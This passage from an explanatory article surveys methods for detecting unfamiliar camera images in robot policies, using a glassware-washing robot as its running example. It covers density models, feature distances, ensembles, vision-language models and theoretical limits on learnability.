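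Their explanation is that the house numbers "sit inside" the photographs. The two collections have similar average pixel values, but the values vary less among the house numbers, like the narrow distribution inside a wide one in Zhang and Wischik's example. For a simplified version of Glow, they derive an approximate formula in which the smaller variance alone gives the house numbers a higher average density, whatever the network has learned. They also tested the idea by moving images' pixel values towards mid-grey, and the densities rose.

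A density model can fail on some unfamiliar images and work on others. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) tests a density model trained on clothing pictures. Density alone separated the clothing from colour photographs and random noise with an AUROC of 1.000. For handwritten digits the AUROC was 0.165, well below chance, so the digits usually scored as more normal than the clothing. A rival score that corrects for each image's complexity raised the AUROC for digits to 0.932 but lowered it for random noise from 1.000 to 0.490, about chance.

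Density models have become much better at producing images since then, but this has not made density a reliable way to detect OOD inputs. Li and colleagues (2025) also examine diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and conclude that generative models remain poorly suited to principled OOD detection.

### Density depends on how the image is recorded

Badly fitted models might explain some of these results. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that the problem would remain even with a perfect model, because density depends on the units and coordinates used to record the data.

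A single pixel is enough to show this. Suppose the intensity x of the light that reaches it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the density is 1 everywhere. Many cameras don't store the intensity itself but something closer to its square root, z = √x. Rewriting a density in new coordinates means dividing it by the rate at which the new coordinate changes with the old one:

p(z) = p(x) / |dz/dx| = 2z

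A dark pixel with x = 0.01 now has z = 0.1 and a density of 0.2, while a bright pixel with x = 0.81 has z = 0.9 and a density of 1.8. A density threshold of 0.5 would flag the dark pixel in the stored values but nothing in the original intensities. Both records contain the same information, since squaring z recovers x.

A conductivity limit doesn't have this weakness. If an engineer switches the readings from microsiemens to millisiemens, or even to their logarithm, and converts the limit in the same way, the same water passes.

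Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for a distribution with positive density everywhere in a convex space and almost any assignment of scores to points, there is a reversible recoding that makes each point's density equal its score. Such a recoding could reverse the density ranking of normal and abnormal images without losing any information. Another recoding makes the density the same everywhere, so a density threshold can't separate normal images from abnormal ones. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives an example in which a change of variables removes the low-density regions where a search would have looked for anomalies.

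They also construct an example with ordinary pixel colours. Most of the pixels are nearly black, with shades spread over a cube of 10 × 10 × 10 units in colour space. A few are white and lie in a cube of a single unit. Both groups have a density of about 0.001, because the white pixels are about a thousand times rarer but occupy a thousandth of the volume. A third group, all one shade of dark grey, has a density of 0.0001. A density threshold therefore picks out the dark grey pixels, which are hard to tell from black, rather than the white ones, which most people would consider odd.

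Le Lan and Dinh point out that image files have already been recoded many times, although they accept the objection that nobody does this to defeat a detector. Manufacturers tune sensors for particular purposes, and software compresses the range of brightness or shrinks the image. None of these steps was designed to make density a good measure of novelty.

Researchers disagree more seriously about whether normal and OOD images can overlap at all. If they never do, a perfect model would give OOD images a density of zero, and the failures would be due to imperfect models. Le Lan and Dinh attribute this view to other work from the same period and reply that even slight pixel noise makes an overlap possible. The dispute may not matter much for a working detector, since real density models are imperfect and spread some probability over all possible images.

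The ratio of an image's density under the training distribution to its density under an OOD distribution doesn't depend on how the camera stores the image, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels out. But the engineer then has to specify the OOD distribution, which is the unknown p_out in Zhang and Wischik's formula. A plain density threshold implicitly assumes one too, because it is equivalent to assuming that OOD images are spread evenly over whatever coordinates the file uses.

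### Testing whether an image is typical

If normal samples lie in a shell, a detector could check whether a new input lies in that shell too. This is the idea behind the typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues. It raises an alarm when the density is unusually high as well as when it is unusually low. For a batch of M images, the test computes

| (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H |

Here p is the density model and H is the average of −log p over the training images. The test raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. This threshold is calculated from repeated random batches of normal images that the model was not trained on. For the standard Gaussian, the test accepts points at a distance of about 388 from the centre and rejects the centre.

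The test can detect the house numbers, but it usually needs more than two images. With a Glow model of CIFAR-10 and a false-alarm rate of about 1%, it flagged 42% of pairs of house numbers and all batches of ten. With a model of ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, it flagged only 20% of batches of ten CIFAR-10 pictures and 74% of batches of 25. With a CIFAR-10 model tested on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different categories, it flagged only about 20% of batches, even with 150 images in each.

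The worst result came from a model trained on celebrity faces. On average, it gave CIFAR photographs a density closer to that of the training faces than it gave new faces. No threshold could reject the photographs without also rejecting new faces.

Batdches are also a problem on a robot because the test assumes that the images in a batch are independent, so that averaging smooths out their differences. Ten successive frames from the wrist camera show nearly the same scene, so their average varies almost as much as a single frame. A threshold based on random batches from many rinses would therefore be too tight for successive frames. Waiting to collect independent images would avoid this, but the arm may drop the flask in the meantime.

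Typicality also reduces the whole image to one number, which very different images can share. In the standard Gaussian, the point whose 150,528 values are all 1 is √150,528 from the centre. It therefore lies in the middle of the shell and passes the test, even though about half the values in a random sample would be below 0. If the centre is a flat grey image, this point is a slightly brighter flat image.

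The test has the same coordinate problem. Le Lan and Dinh note that when the data are recoded so that the density is the same everywhere, every possible batch has exactly the average density, so the test never flags one.

### What a limit means

USP's conductivity limits are based on a decision about how much salt to accept, so they would be the same even if every sample ever tested had been far cleaner. Ranges, hulls and density thresholds instead describe what the training images were like, so they don't show whether a departure from those images does any harm.

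Choosing better pixel limits would not solve this problem, because no pixel value has a consequence by itself. A value of 200 in the middle of the picture may come from soap left on a flask, the reflection of a ceiling lamp or a white label on clean glass. The soap matters and the reflection probably doesn't, but the difference depends on the surrounding pixels and on what the robot is about to do. Density has the same problem, because there is no way to calculate how much more likely the arm is to break a beaker when an image needs one more bit per dimension.

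Engineers can still use limits on pixel values to check the camera itself. If every pixel stays at 0 for a second while the lamps are on, the camera has failed or something is covering the lens. This check works because the engineer knows what causes such a reading and knows that the robot can't work from a black image.

An engineer usually can't tell what is wrong from an unusual pixel value alone. If a pixel shows 231 and its highest value in training was 228, the engineer has to look at the picture to find out why. When water conductivity is above its limit, the engineer already knows that the water contains too many ions and can flush the pipe.

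## How do image detectors decide that a picture is unfamiliar?

Most image detectors pass the picture through one or more neural networks and compute a score from the result, rather than setting limits on individual pixels. The score can therefore depend on combinations of pixels, such as the outline of a flask. Depending on the method, it may be based on a classifier's confidence, the picture's distance from the training images in feature space, the error in reconstructing the picture, the spread between several networks' outputs, or a verdict in words.

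### Classifier confidence

An image classifier computes one number for each category it knows, called a logit. Suppose a classifier sorts wrist-camera pictures into beakers, flasks and cylinders. The softmax function converts the logits f₁, f₂, … into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ(x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline in 2016, after finding that it tends to be lower for images from outside the known categories. Since a low probability is the warning sign, the score is

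s(x) = 1 − maxₖ pₖ(x)

The energy score, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, also uses the overall size of the logits:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x))

Higher energy indicates a more unusual picture. If one picture has logits 9, 4 and 4 and another has 5, 0 and 0, the largest softmax probability is 98.7% for both, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Their energies are about −9.0 and −5.0, so an energy detector rates the second picture as more unusual.

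Both scores take almost no extra computation if the classifier is already running. They measure how strongly the network favours the categories it knows, and an unfamiliar picture can still score well. Li and colleagues tested 14 classifiers with thresholds that accepted 95% of normal photographs. On average, scores of this kind missed more than 60% of the OOD photographs.

Many robot policies output distances and angles rather than categories, so they have no logits from which to compute either score. The confidence of a separately trained glassware classifier would reveal little about the policy. Some VLAs output movements as tokens, each picked from a fixed list with a probability, so softmax confidence is available for them. But it would drop whenever two beakers stood equally close to the gripper, even if the picture was familiar. Detectors that use distances, reconstruction errors or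 differences between networks don't require categories, so they suit most policies better.

### Distance in feature space

A vision network often computes several hundred or a few thousand features for each picture. Write z for the list of them. From the training images, an engineer computes the average list μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new picture is

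D²(x) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

If the features are uncorrelated, the calculation amounts to dividing each feature's deviation from its average by its standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them up.

Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, both with an average of 0. The first has a standard deviation of 1 and the second 0.2. A picture at (1.5, 0) has a squared distance of (1.5/1)² = 2.25, while one at (0, 1) has (1/0.2)² = 25. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, the fraction of normal pictures with a squared distance above t is e^(−t/2), so a threshold of 9.21 gives 1% false alarms. This threshold flags only the second picture, even though it is nearer to the average in ordinary distance, because a deviation of 1 is routine for the first feature but very rare for the second.

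For a Gaussian, this is the same as a threshold on density, except that it applies to features rather than pixels. It works only if unfamiliar pictures have unusual features. The original version, which Lee and colleagues published in 2018, computes a separate average for each category and uses the distance to the nearest average. Robot demonstrations have no category labels, so a robot's detector would normally use a single average.

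*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) tested the single-average version on DINOv3, a family of vision models pretrained on a huge collection of unlabelled pictures. The paper left the models unchanged and fitted only μ and Σ. SSB-hard and NINCO are near-OOD collections for ImageNet-200, a set of photographs in 200 categories.

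| Normal images | OOD images | AUROC, smallest model | AUROC, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.997 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.970 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard | 0.714 | 0.865 |
| ImageNet-200 | NINCO | 0.700 | 0.908 |

House numbers, which density models of pixels had failed to detect, are easy to detect here. The near-OOD collections remain harder, but a larger model helps a great deal. Barkley and colleagues also tried a more elaborate detector that trains a small diffusion model on the features. On ImageNet-200, the average difference between the two detectors shrank from 0.093 with the smallest DINOv3 model to 0.005 with the largest, so good features seem to matter more than the choice of detector. That may explain why *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025), which used ResNet-18, a much smaller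 network, found plain Mahalanobis distance weak on near-OOD images.

Larger models have not removed the problem entirely. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled normal and OOD photographs, using features from the largest model of the previous generation, DINOv2. Even with these labels, the classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95 on a hard near-OOD collection. A rack of near-identical glassware may be harder, because a glass beaker and a clear plastic one differ less than most categories in these collections.

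Mahalanobis distance also assumes that normal features form a single, roughly elliptical cloud, which *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for robots and other agents that learn by trial and error, lists among its main limitations. If pictures of a full rack form one cloud and pictures of an empty rack another, the average lies between them, where there may be no normal pictures at all. A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this by storing the features zᵢ of every training image and computing the distance to the closest:

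d(x) = minᵢ ‖z − zᵢ‖

This takes more memory and time. Storing 2,048 features for each of the glassware robot's 20,000 images would take about 164 megabytes, and the detector would search them for every new frame. *Adapting by Analogy* replaces distance with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two feature lists and ignores their magnitudes.

Both kinds of distance can use features from the policy itself. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) did this for a policy that takes 3D point clouds instead of pictures, and found Mahalanobis distance the most stable of the alternatives it tried. When scoring normal frames to set a threshold, it excluded each frame's own rollout from the comparison data. Otherwise, the nearly identical frame from a moment earlier would make each one look more familiar than a normal frame from a new rollout.

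### A robot reaching for a door handle

*Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues, 2025) presents a nearest-neighbour detector for an arm with a camera on its wrist. The arm's policy was trained in simulation to reach a door handle. On the real door, it succeeded in 16 of 25 attempts when nobody interfered.

To record normal data, the researchers ran the policy from varied starting positions and added some frames recorded while they steered the arm by hand, giving 3,700 images in total. They then fine-tuned a ResNet-50 network on these images using DINO, the training method that the DINO models are named after. DINO needs no labels, because it trains a network to give similar outputs for differently cropped, recoloured and blurred versions of the same picture. The fine-tuned network produced 2,048 features per image. The researchers fine-tuned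 because an off-the-shelf pretrained network had detected anomalies less well. Barkley and colleagues, however, got good results without fine-tuning. The difference may come from the networks or from the images, since a wrist camera's view of a door is unlike most photographs on the web.

The staged anomalies were a hand blocking the view, an object covering the handle, and a path that strayed until the handle was out of sight. The researchers labelled 692 further frames, a fifth of them anomalous, and chose the threshold with the best F-score, which balances missed anomalies against false alarms. They then tested the detector on another 467 frames.

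| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 96 anomalous frames | 79 | 17 |
| 371 normal frames | 28 | 343 |

These counts follow from the published precision of 73.8% (the share of alarms that were correct) and detection rate of 82.3%. The false-alarm rate is 28/371, or 7.5%. The detector processed 15 frames a second on a laptop with a graphics card, so a normal run would produce about one false alarm per second, probably in bursts. Many of the false alarms came from frames blurred by the arm's own motion, even though training had included artificially blurred images. One of the misses was a collision between the gripper and the handle.

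After an alarm, the robot tried up to three recovery steps in order: pausing for four or five seconds, shifting its arm by about two centimetres, and restarting from a position that had worked before. In 20 trials with staged anomalies, the policy never succeeded on its own but succeeded 15 times with detection and recovery. Restarting accounted for nine of the successes, and the other two steps for three each.

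Some of the improvement probably comes from the extra attempts, since the success rate was higher with anomalies and recovery (75%) than with neither (64%). The researchers didn't compare their detector with restarting at random. They also set the threshold using the same kinds of anomaly they staged in the trials, so the result doesn't show how the detector would handle a kind they hadn't anticipated.

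A second experiment used Octo, a general-purpose pretrained policy, to put an apple-like object in a bowl. Anomalies such as a covered camera or an upside-down bowl lasted a few seconds. Octo succeeded in 48% of 25 trials without recovery and 60% with it, a difference of only three trials.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and then redraws it from them. Engineers train it on normal images only, expecting it to redraw unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the average squared difference between the n values of the picture x and those of the redrawn version x̂:

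s(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Scoring a picture by an autoencoder's reconstruction error needs no labels or access to the policy, and it takes one pass through the autoencoder at run time. But the error also depends on how hard the picture is to reconstruct. Glints on wet glass could give a familiar picture a large error, while a lens covered in steam produces a smooth grey picture that may be easy to reconstruct.

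In *InFeR*, Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025) observed both problems in robot navigation. They trained several detectors on 30 hours of normal driving and tested them on 180 ten-second recordings. Half of these ended with a black camera image, a blocked path or an obstacle suddenly close to the robot. Reconstruction error often missed blocked paths with few visual details, and it raised false alarms on fine textures.

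The same autoencoder did better when Wang and colleagues ignored the redrawn picture and scored the compressed numbers. In this type of autoencoder, the network outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s for each compressed number, and training keeps these close to 0 and 1. The score adds up the following quantity, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, over all the numbers:

½ (m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

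The score is 0 when m = 0 and s = 1, and rises to 4.5 when m = 3 and s = 1. The best detector in the study applied this score inside the policy, between the part that processes images and the part that outputs movements. On a four-legged robot, it detected all 60 black images and blocked paths and 18 of 20 sudden obstacles. Adding the detector meant retraining the policy, which lowered the success rate from 90% to 80% on one of two ordinary driving tasks and did not change it on the other.

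Diffusion models can replace the autoencoder. One method adds noise to a picture and uses the model to remove it, while another hides parts of the picture and uses the model to fill them in. In the comparison by Barkley and colleagues, the first method took 350 network passes per image and the second took 10,000. At a hypothetical 10 milliseconds per pass, they would take 3.5 seconds and 100 seconds, far too long to stop an arm in time. Their average AUROCs over six pairs of image collections were 0.632 and 0.854. Mahalanobis distance with the largest DINOv3 model averaged 0.991 using one pass per image, though DINOv3 had the advantage of far more pretraining data.

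### Disagreement between several networks

Engineers can also train a deep ensemble, a 2017 method that uses several copies of a network, each with different random starting weights and a different order or selection of training data. The copies should give similar outputs on kinds of images that were common in training, and may differ on kinds that were rare.

The method suits continuous movements because the variance of the proposed movements can serve as the score. Suppose five policies receive a familiar picture and propose moving the gripper 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 mm to the left. The variance is 0.4 mm². For a picture with an unfamiliar funnel, they might propose 2, 7, 9, 14 and 18 mm. The average is the same, but the variance is 30.8 mm². *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) describes a threshold set at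 a high quantile of the variance on expert data, so only a small share of the expert's own examples exceeds it. In its experiments with one type of learner, the variance often stayed below this threshold, so the signal was almost always favourable.

An ensemble's outputs can have low variance even when a picture is unfamiliar. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which tests networks that approximate engineering simulations, notes that an ensemble does not explicitly compare new inputs with the training inputs. If all its members have learned the same mistake, their outputs agree and the variance stays low.

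Training, storage and computation grow with the number of networks in an ensemble. Ensemble-based detectors typically use at least five, according to *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026), and Wang and colleagues consider them often too demanding for real-time navigation. Studies conflict on whether lighter substitutes perform as well. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that a full ensemble was better at separating CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers than versions whose members share most of their weights. In *Courtroom Analogy* (2026), however, a single network with several internal "experts" scored 91.6 out of 100 on the same two collections, compared with 84.8 for five separate networks.

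For robot policies, a distance score may do the same job. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, compared ensembles of two policies with a score from the features of one. The policy was SmolVLA, a VLA that outputs continuous movements. Their score starts from the similarity between two feature lists:

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²)

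The parameter ℓ sets how quickly the similarity k falls with distance. With a single stored training example, the score is almost exactly 1 − k². The score is close to 0 for an identical input, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and over 0.999 at 3ℓ. With many examples, a matrix calculation accounts for overlap between them, so a hundred near-identical frames don't count as a hundred separate pieces of evidence.

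On ten simulated household tasks, this score was about as good as the ensembles at ranking tasks by success rate and at choosing which new demonstrations to collect, and it was up to about 50 times faster to compute. Keller and colleagues caution that good results on this test mostly reflect recognising which tasks had few demonstrations, and are weaker evidence of detecting unusual situations within a task. They also computed separate scores for the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions, which can help identify the unfamiliar input.

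Ensembles may also react to the wrong changes. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) trained three networks to predict the next camera image's features from recent frames and the robot's movement, in a simulation where a robot pushes a T-shaped block. When they made the floor slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose by a factor of 2.8, but disagreement between the networks fell by about a quarter. The detector flagged 2% of those rollouts, which is below its 5% false-alarm rate. A lighting change that had no effect on how the block moved raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. Khan and Šiljak don't expect a more varied ensemble to help, because their networks made no use of how the block had responded to earlier pushes.

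### Training with sample outliers

The methods so far can work with normal images alone, but engineers can also collect examples of unfamiliar ones. In outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2018, a classifier learns to label normal images correctly and to spread its probabilities evenly over outliers. For K categories, training minimises

average over normal images of [−log p_y(x)] + λ · average over outliers of [−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x)]

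where y is the correct category and λ sets the weight of the second part. The classifier is no slower to run afterwards, so the main cost is collecting the outliers.

It is unclear how well outlier exposure works for outliers unlike those used in training. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, Diers and Pigorsch (2022) used photographs of food as outliers and trained a second model to recognise them from a classifier's output probabilities. They report that it also worked well on unrelated image collections. Li and colleagues had more limited success when they trained a classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines and to label cups and skyscrapers as "other". It also labelled bottles and cans as "other", but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like the known categories. In another of their tests, outlier exposure improved the detection of most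 new kinds of object, but reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed.

Sample outliers can also teach a detector the wrong distinction. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 2,598 photographs of clean roads and 28,788 of damaged ones, and its AUROC was about 1.0. But the two sets came from different cameras and places, and the detector raised false alarms on lane markings. They conclude that it had learned to recognise which collection a photograph came from rather than damage.

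A policy that outputs movements doesn't assign probabilities to categories. Engineers can instead train a small separate classifier on the policy's features, using normal frames and staged anomalies. For the glassware robot, they might use its own camera to photograph the rack with cables, gloves and funnels in it. The classifier would probably flag a different cable, but there is little reason to expect it to flag a clear plastic beaker.

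### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and produces text, so an engineer can ask it whether a scene looks abnormal. The model needs no training images from the robot and can use general knowledge, such as the fact that a cracked flask may break.

Runwal and colleagues tested this for self-driving cars with Cosmos-Reason1, a seven-billion-parameter model that Nvidia adapted for robotics. They prompted it to answer with one word, "Anomaly" or "Normal". At first, each frame took about 25 seconds. Storing each weight in four bits and using faster software cut this to about half a second, during which a gripper moving at 250 mm per second travels 125 mm. With another four-bit format, 83% of the model's alarms on still photographs of roads were correct, but it detected only 47% of the damaged photographs. On video, the detection rate with that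 format fell to 10.6%.

Larger models recognise some robot errors well. In *RC-NF*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 rate simulated robot tasks for abnormality once a second. GPT-5 reached an AUROC of 0.91 when the gripper failed to close and 0.89 when an object slipped from it. When the arm moved towards the wrong compartment, all three models scored close to chance, at 0.49 to 0.53. Models also had difficulty with photographs of real oddities in everyday scenes. On *CAVE*, a 2025 test of common-sense anomalies, the best model, GPT-4o, had an F-score of 57%. Newer models may well do better on both tests.

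A general-purpose model also has no information about the policy's training images. It may classify a plastic funnel in a laboratory sink as normal because funnels are common there, even if no demonstration contained one. It may also miss that someone has knocked the camera, because the picture can still show an ordinary rack. An engineer can describe the training conditions in the prompt, for example "glass vessels only, under ceiling lights", but has to know which conditions affect the policy.

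## Can one detector catch every kind of unfamiliar image?

Each of these detectors does well on some unfamiliar images and badly on others. A detector that learns only from normal images can't work on them all, no matter how it computes its score or how many images it trains on.

### One set of training images, two correct answers

Suppose two laboratories buy the same glassware robot, with the same policy and the same 20,000 training images, none of which shows a red cup. The first laboratory regularly washes red plastic measuring cups. The second doesn't wash plastic, so a red cup on its rack is somebody's coffee cup. The wrist cameras in both laboratories then take identical pictures of a red cup. A detector trained only on the training images must produce the same result for both, so it will either raise a false alarm in the first laboratory or miss the coffee cup in the second.

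Randomizing the decision doesn't help. If the detector flags the cup with probability q, its probability of error is q in the first laboratory and 1 − q in the second. These add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more.

The two laboratories could easily have the same training images. If one rinse in a thousand in the first laboratory involves a red cup, there is a 95% chance (0.999⁵⁰) that 50 demonstrations include none. Recording 3,000 demonstrations would reduce that chance to 5% and take about 33 hours, but the same problem would then arise with objects that turn up once in 100,000 rinses.

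Letting the detector learn from new images during use doesn't remove the problem either. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) considers detectors that adjust their threshold using old normal examples and a stream of new, unlabelled inputs. It constructs two situations where these observations have the same distribution but the correct answers differ. Any such detector chooses its threshold in the same way in both, so someone has to supply labels or an assumption that separates the two. For the red cup, a technician could say whether such cups belong on the rack.

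Li and colleagues also conclude that the definition of OOD is up to the user. Their example is a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is about 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that learns the frequency of every breed will therefore rate any dog as far more unusual than any cat. That might suit someone looking for rare breeds, but it is useless to someone who wants to detect other species, and nobody can tell from the photographs alone which the user wants.

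### What the impossibility theorems prove

*GradPCA* (2025) proves that for any detector and any training distribution, there is an OOD distribution on which the detector does no better than guessing. Such a distribution is easy to construct if the detector accepts some unusual images. For example, if the detector flags 5% of normal images, the distribution can be a set of unusual images with the same 5% flag rate. On an equal mix of the two, the detector correctly classifies 95% of the normal images and 5% of the unusual ones, or half overall.

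A detector that reduces each image to one score can miss a change in its inputs even after collecting many scores. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends a 2021 result about such detectors. If different images can have the same score, there are other distributions of images whose scores are spread exactly like those of normal images. For example, if the score is average brightness, replacing every normal image with a blank grey card of the same brightness would leave the scores unchanged, so even a million of them would not reveal the switch.

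These theorems use an OOD distribution chosen to suit a particular detector. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask more broadly whether detection is learnable across a collection of possible pairs of normal and OOD distributions, a question they first took up in a 2022 conference paper. They call detection learnable if, as the number of normal examples grows, some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest that its family of rules allows, at a rate that holds for every pair in the collection.

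If the collection includes every possible pair, detection is not learnable, because some of the distributions overlap. Suppose a glass beaker and a clear plastic one look identical from one angle, and this view makes up 10% of normal images and 50% of OOD images. The best response depends on α, the share of incoming images that are OOD:

| Share of OOD images (α) | Error from flagging the view | Error from accepting it | Better choice |
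|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% | 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% | accept |
| 30% | 0.7 × 0.1 = 7% | 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% | flag |

The normal examples are the same in both rows and contain no information about α, so no algorithm can learn the better choice from them. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that detection is still learnable in some overlapping cases if α is fixed and known in advance.

Fang and colleagues next assume that no image can belong to both distributions. Detection is still not learnable if the algorithm chooses from a family of rules with a finite VC dimension, as neural networks of a fixed size generally have. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules can divide into two groups in every possible way. The theorem also requires that every image has at least one rule that flags it, and that the number of images a rule can accept has no limit. A finite VC dimension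 normally guarantees that learning is possible in ordinary classification, but the guarantee fails here because the training examples come from only one of the two distributions.

Digital images can avoid this result only in theory. Fang and colleagues prove that, for distributions that don't overlap, a sufficiently large network of a standard type can learn to detect OOD inputs if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible colour images of 224 × 224 pixels is finite, but it has more than 362,000 digits. An algorithm that accepted only images it had already seen would technically satisfy the definition, since it would eventually see every normal image, but no one could collect them all.

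### Why more examples may not help

A "no free lunch" theorem shows that no algorithm can do well on every problem in a sufficiently broad class. Garov and Chaudhuri prove one for OOD detection. It applies to classes of problems in which arbitrarily large sets of inputs can be divided into normal and OOD in any way, with any probabilities for the inputs within each group.

For example, suppose 2,000 pictures are normal and 1,000 are OOD, each picture is equally likely within its group, and α is 10%. The algorithm sees 1,000 examples, all normal, which leaves at least 2,000 pictures unseen. Because any division into the two groups is possible, the algorithm can't tell which of the unseen pictures are OOD. If it accepts them all, it misses every OOD input, for an error of 10%. If it flags them all, it also flags at least half of the normal inputs, for an error of at least 45%.

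In general, an algorithm with a fixed number of examples can't guarantee an error below the smaller of α and (1 − α)/2. When α is at most one third, that limit is α, the same error as a detector that never raises an alarm.

An algorithm could instead keep collecting examples until it determines that it has enough. Garov and Chaudhuri's α(1 − α) bound applies to these algorithms, and it also limits detection when the normal region is convex. Garov and Chaudhuri derive the bound by comparing cases that the algorithm can't reliably distinguish.

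Suppose normal inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one case they fill the whole interval. In each of the other cases they leave a tiny gap, and the only OOD input is a number y inside it. However many examples the algorithm takes, the gap can be so narrow that the examples would probably look the same if there were no gap.

Let q be the probability that the algorithm accepts y, and assume for simplicity that q is the same for every number in the interval. If y is OOD, the error is at least αq. If there is no gap, the algorithm rejects a share 1 − q of the normal inputs on average, so the error is at least (1 − α)(1 − q). Raising q increases the first error and reduces the second. They are equal when q = 1 − α, and each is then

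α(1 − α)

No choice of q makes both errors smaller than this. So if 10% of inputs are OOD, even unlimited data can lower the guaranteed error only from 10% to 9%, unless the engineer assumes more about the two distributions.

### Conditions that make detection learnable

One such assumption is a known minimum distance τ between OOD and normal inputs, which allows the algorithm to accept a ball around each training example. If the normal region also has a known maximum diameter R, Garov and Chaudhuri show that the following number of examples is enough for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − ε:

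N = (M/ε) · ln(M/ε), where M = (2√d · R/τ)^d

Here d is the number of dimensions. If R is ten times τ and ε is 5%, the formula gives about 155,000 examples in two dimensions and about 79 billion in five. The guarantee covers even the worst-case distribution, so far fewer examples may be enough for real data.

The distance can be measured in a network's feature space instead of between pixel values. Garov and Chaudhuri note that a suitably trained network may separate normal and OOD inputs in that space, and distance-based detectors rely on this separation. Fang and colleagues show that a nearest-neighbour detector's error approaches the lowest possible error if OOD inputs are far enough from normal ones, all inputs lie in a bounded, closed region, and the normal categories are learnable.

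Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is learnable without a minimum distance if the distributions don't overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth density f. For some known constants C and γ, the density must satisfy

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C · |x − y|^γ

Suppose the inputs are single numbers and the OOD density is the smooth one, with C = 2 and γ = 1. The OOD density is zero at every normal example because the distributions don't overlap, so at a distance t from an example it is at most 2t. The probability that an OOD input falls within 0.1 of a given example is therefore at most 0.02. An algorithm can accept inputs in a small enough neighbourhood of each example and still miss few OOD inputs.

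If the normal density is the smooth one, it falls to zero before reaching any OOD input, so an algorithm can accept only the regions where examples are dense. This density threshold comes with a guarantee here. As before, the engineer needs a limit on the size of the normal region to calculate in advance how many examples are needed.

These conditions are hard to check for camera images. We can't tell from the training images how smooth the OOD density is, and C depends on how the camera stores brightness. Garov and Chaudhuri say that most standard distributions, such as the Gaussian, are smooth enough. But the theorem's other condition, that the distributions don't overlap, fails for a Gaussian because its density is positive everywhere.

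Fang and colleagues give two more sets of conditions. One assumes that inputs lie in a bounded region and that the normal ones come from one of a finite number of known distributions. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each of these distributions, the family contains a single rule that does almost as well as possible on the normal inputs and on every OOD distribution that might accompany them. They conjectured that a condition of this kind was enough more generally, as long as the rules were learnable in ordinary classification. Garov and Chaudhuri disproved this using the interval with a tiny gap.

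The other set of conditions requires an equal mixture of normal and OOD inputs to have a density that stays between two positive limits throughout a finite region. The upper limit prevents OOD inputs from being concentrated in a tiny area. The lower limit means that any sizeable area without normal examples probably contains OOD inputs. Detection is then learnable with a suitable family of rules that includes one that makes no errors. These conditions might hold in a small, enclosed setting where every possible input is reasonably common, but a laboratory has many possible objects that rarely appear.

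### Missing features and irrelevant features

The theorems don't show how often detectors fail on ordinary photographs. Li and colleagues studied these failures using features from image classifiers and found two causes. Either the features didn't differ between normal and OOD images, or some did but the detector gave them too little weight.

A detector that relies on a classifier's features can miss unfamiliar images if the classifier hasn't learned the features that distinguish them from familiar ones. To demonstrate this, researchers trained a small network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart. It was 95% accurate on new pictures of these classes. They then showed it dogs. Distinguishing cats from trucks doesn't require any feature on which cats and dogs differ, and the network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs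 with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

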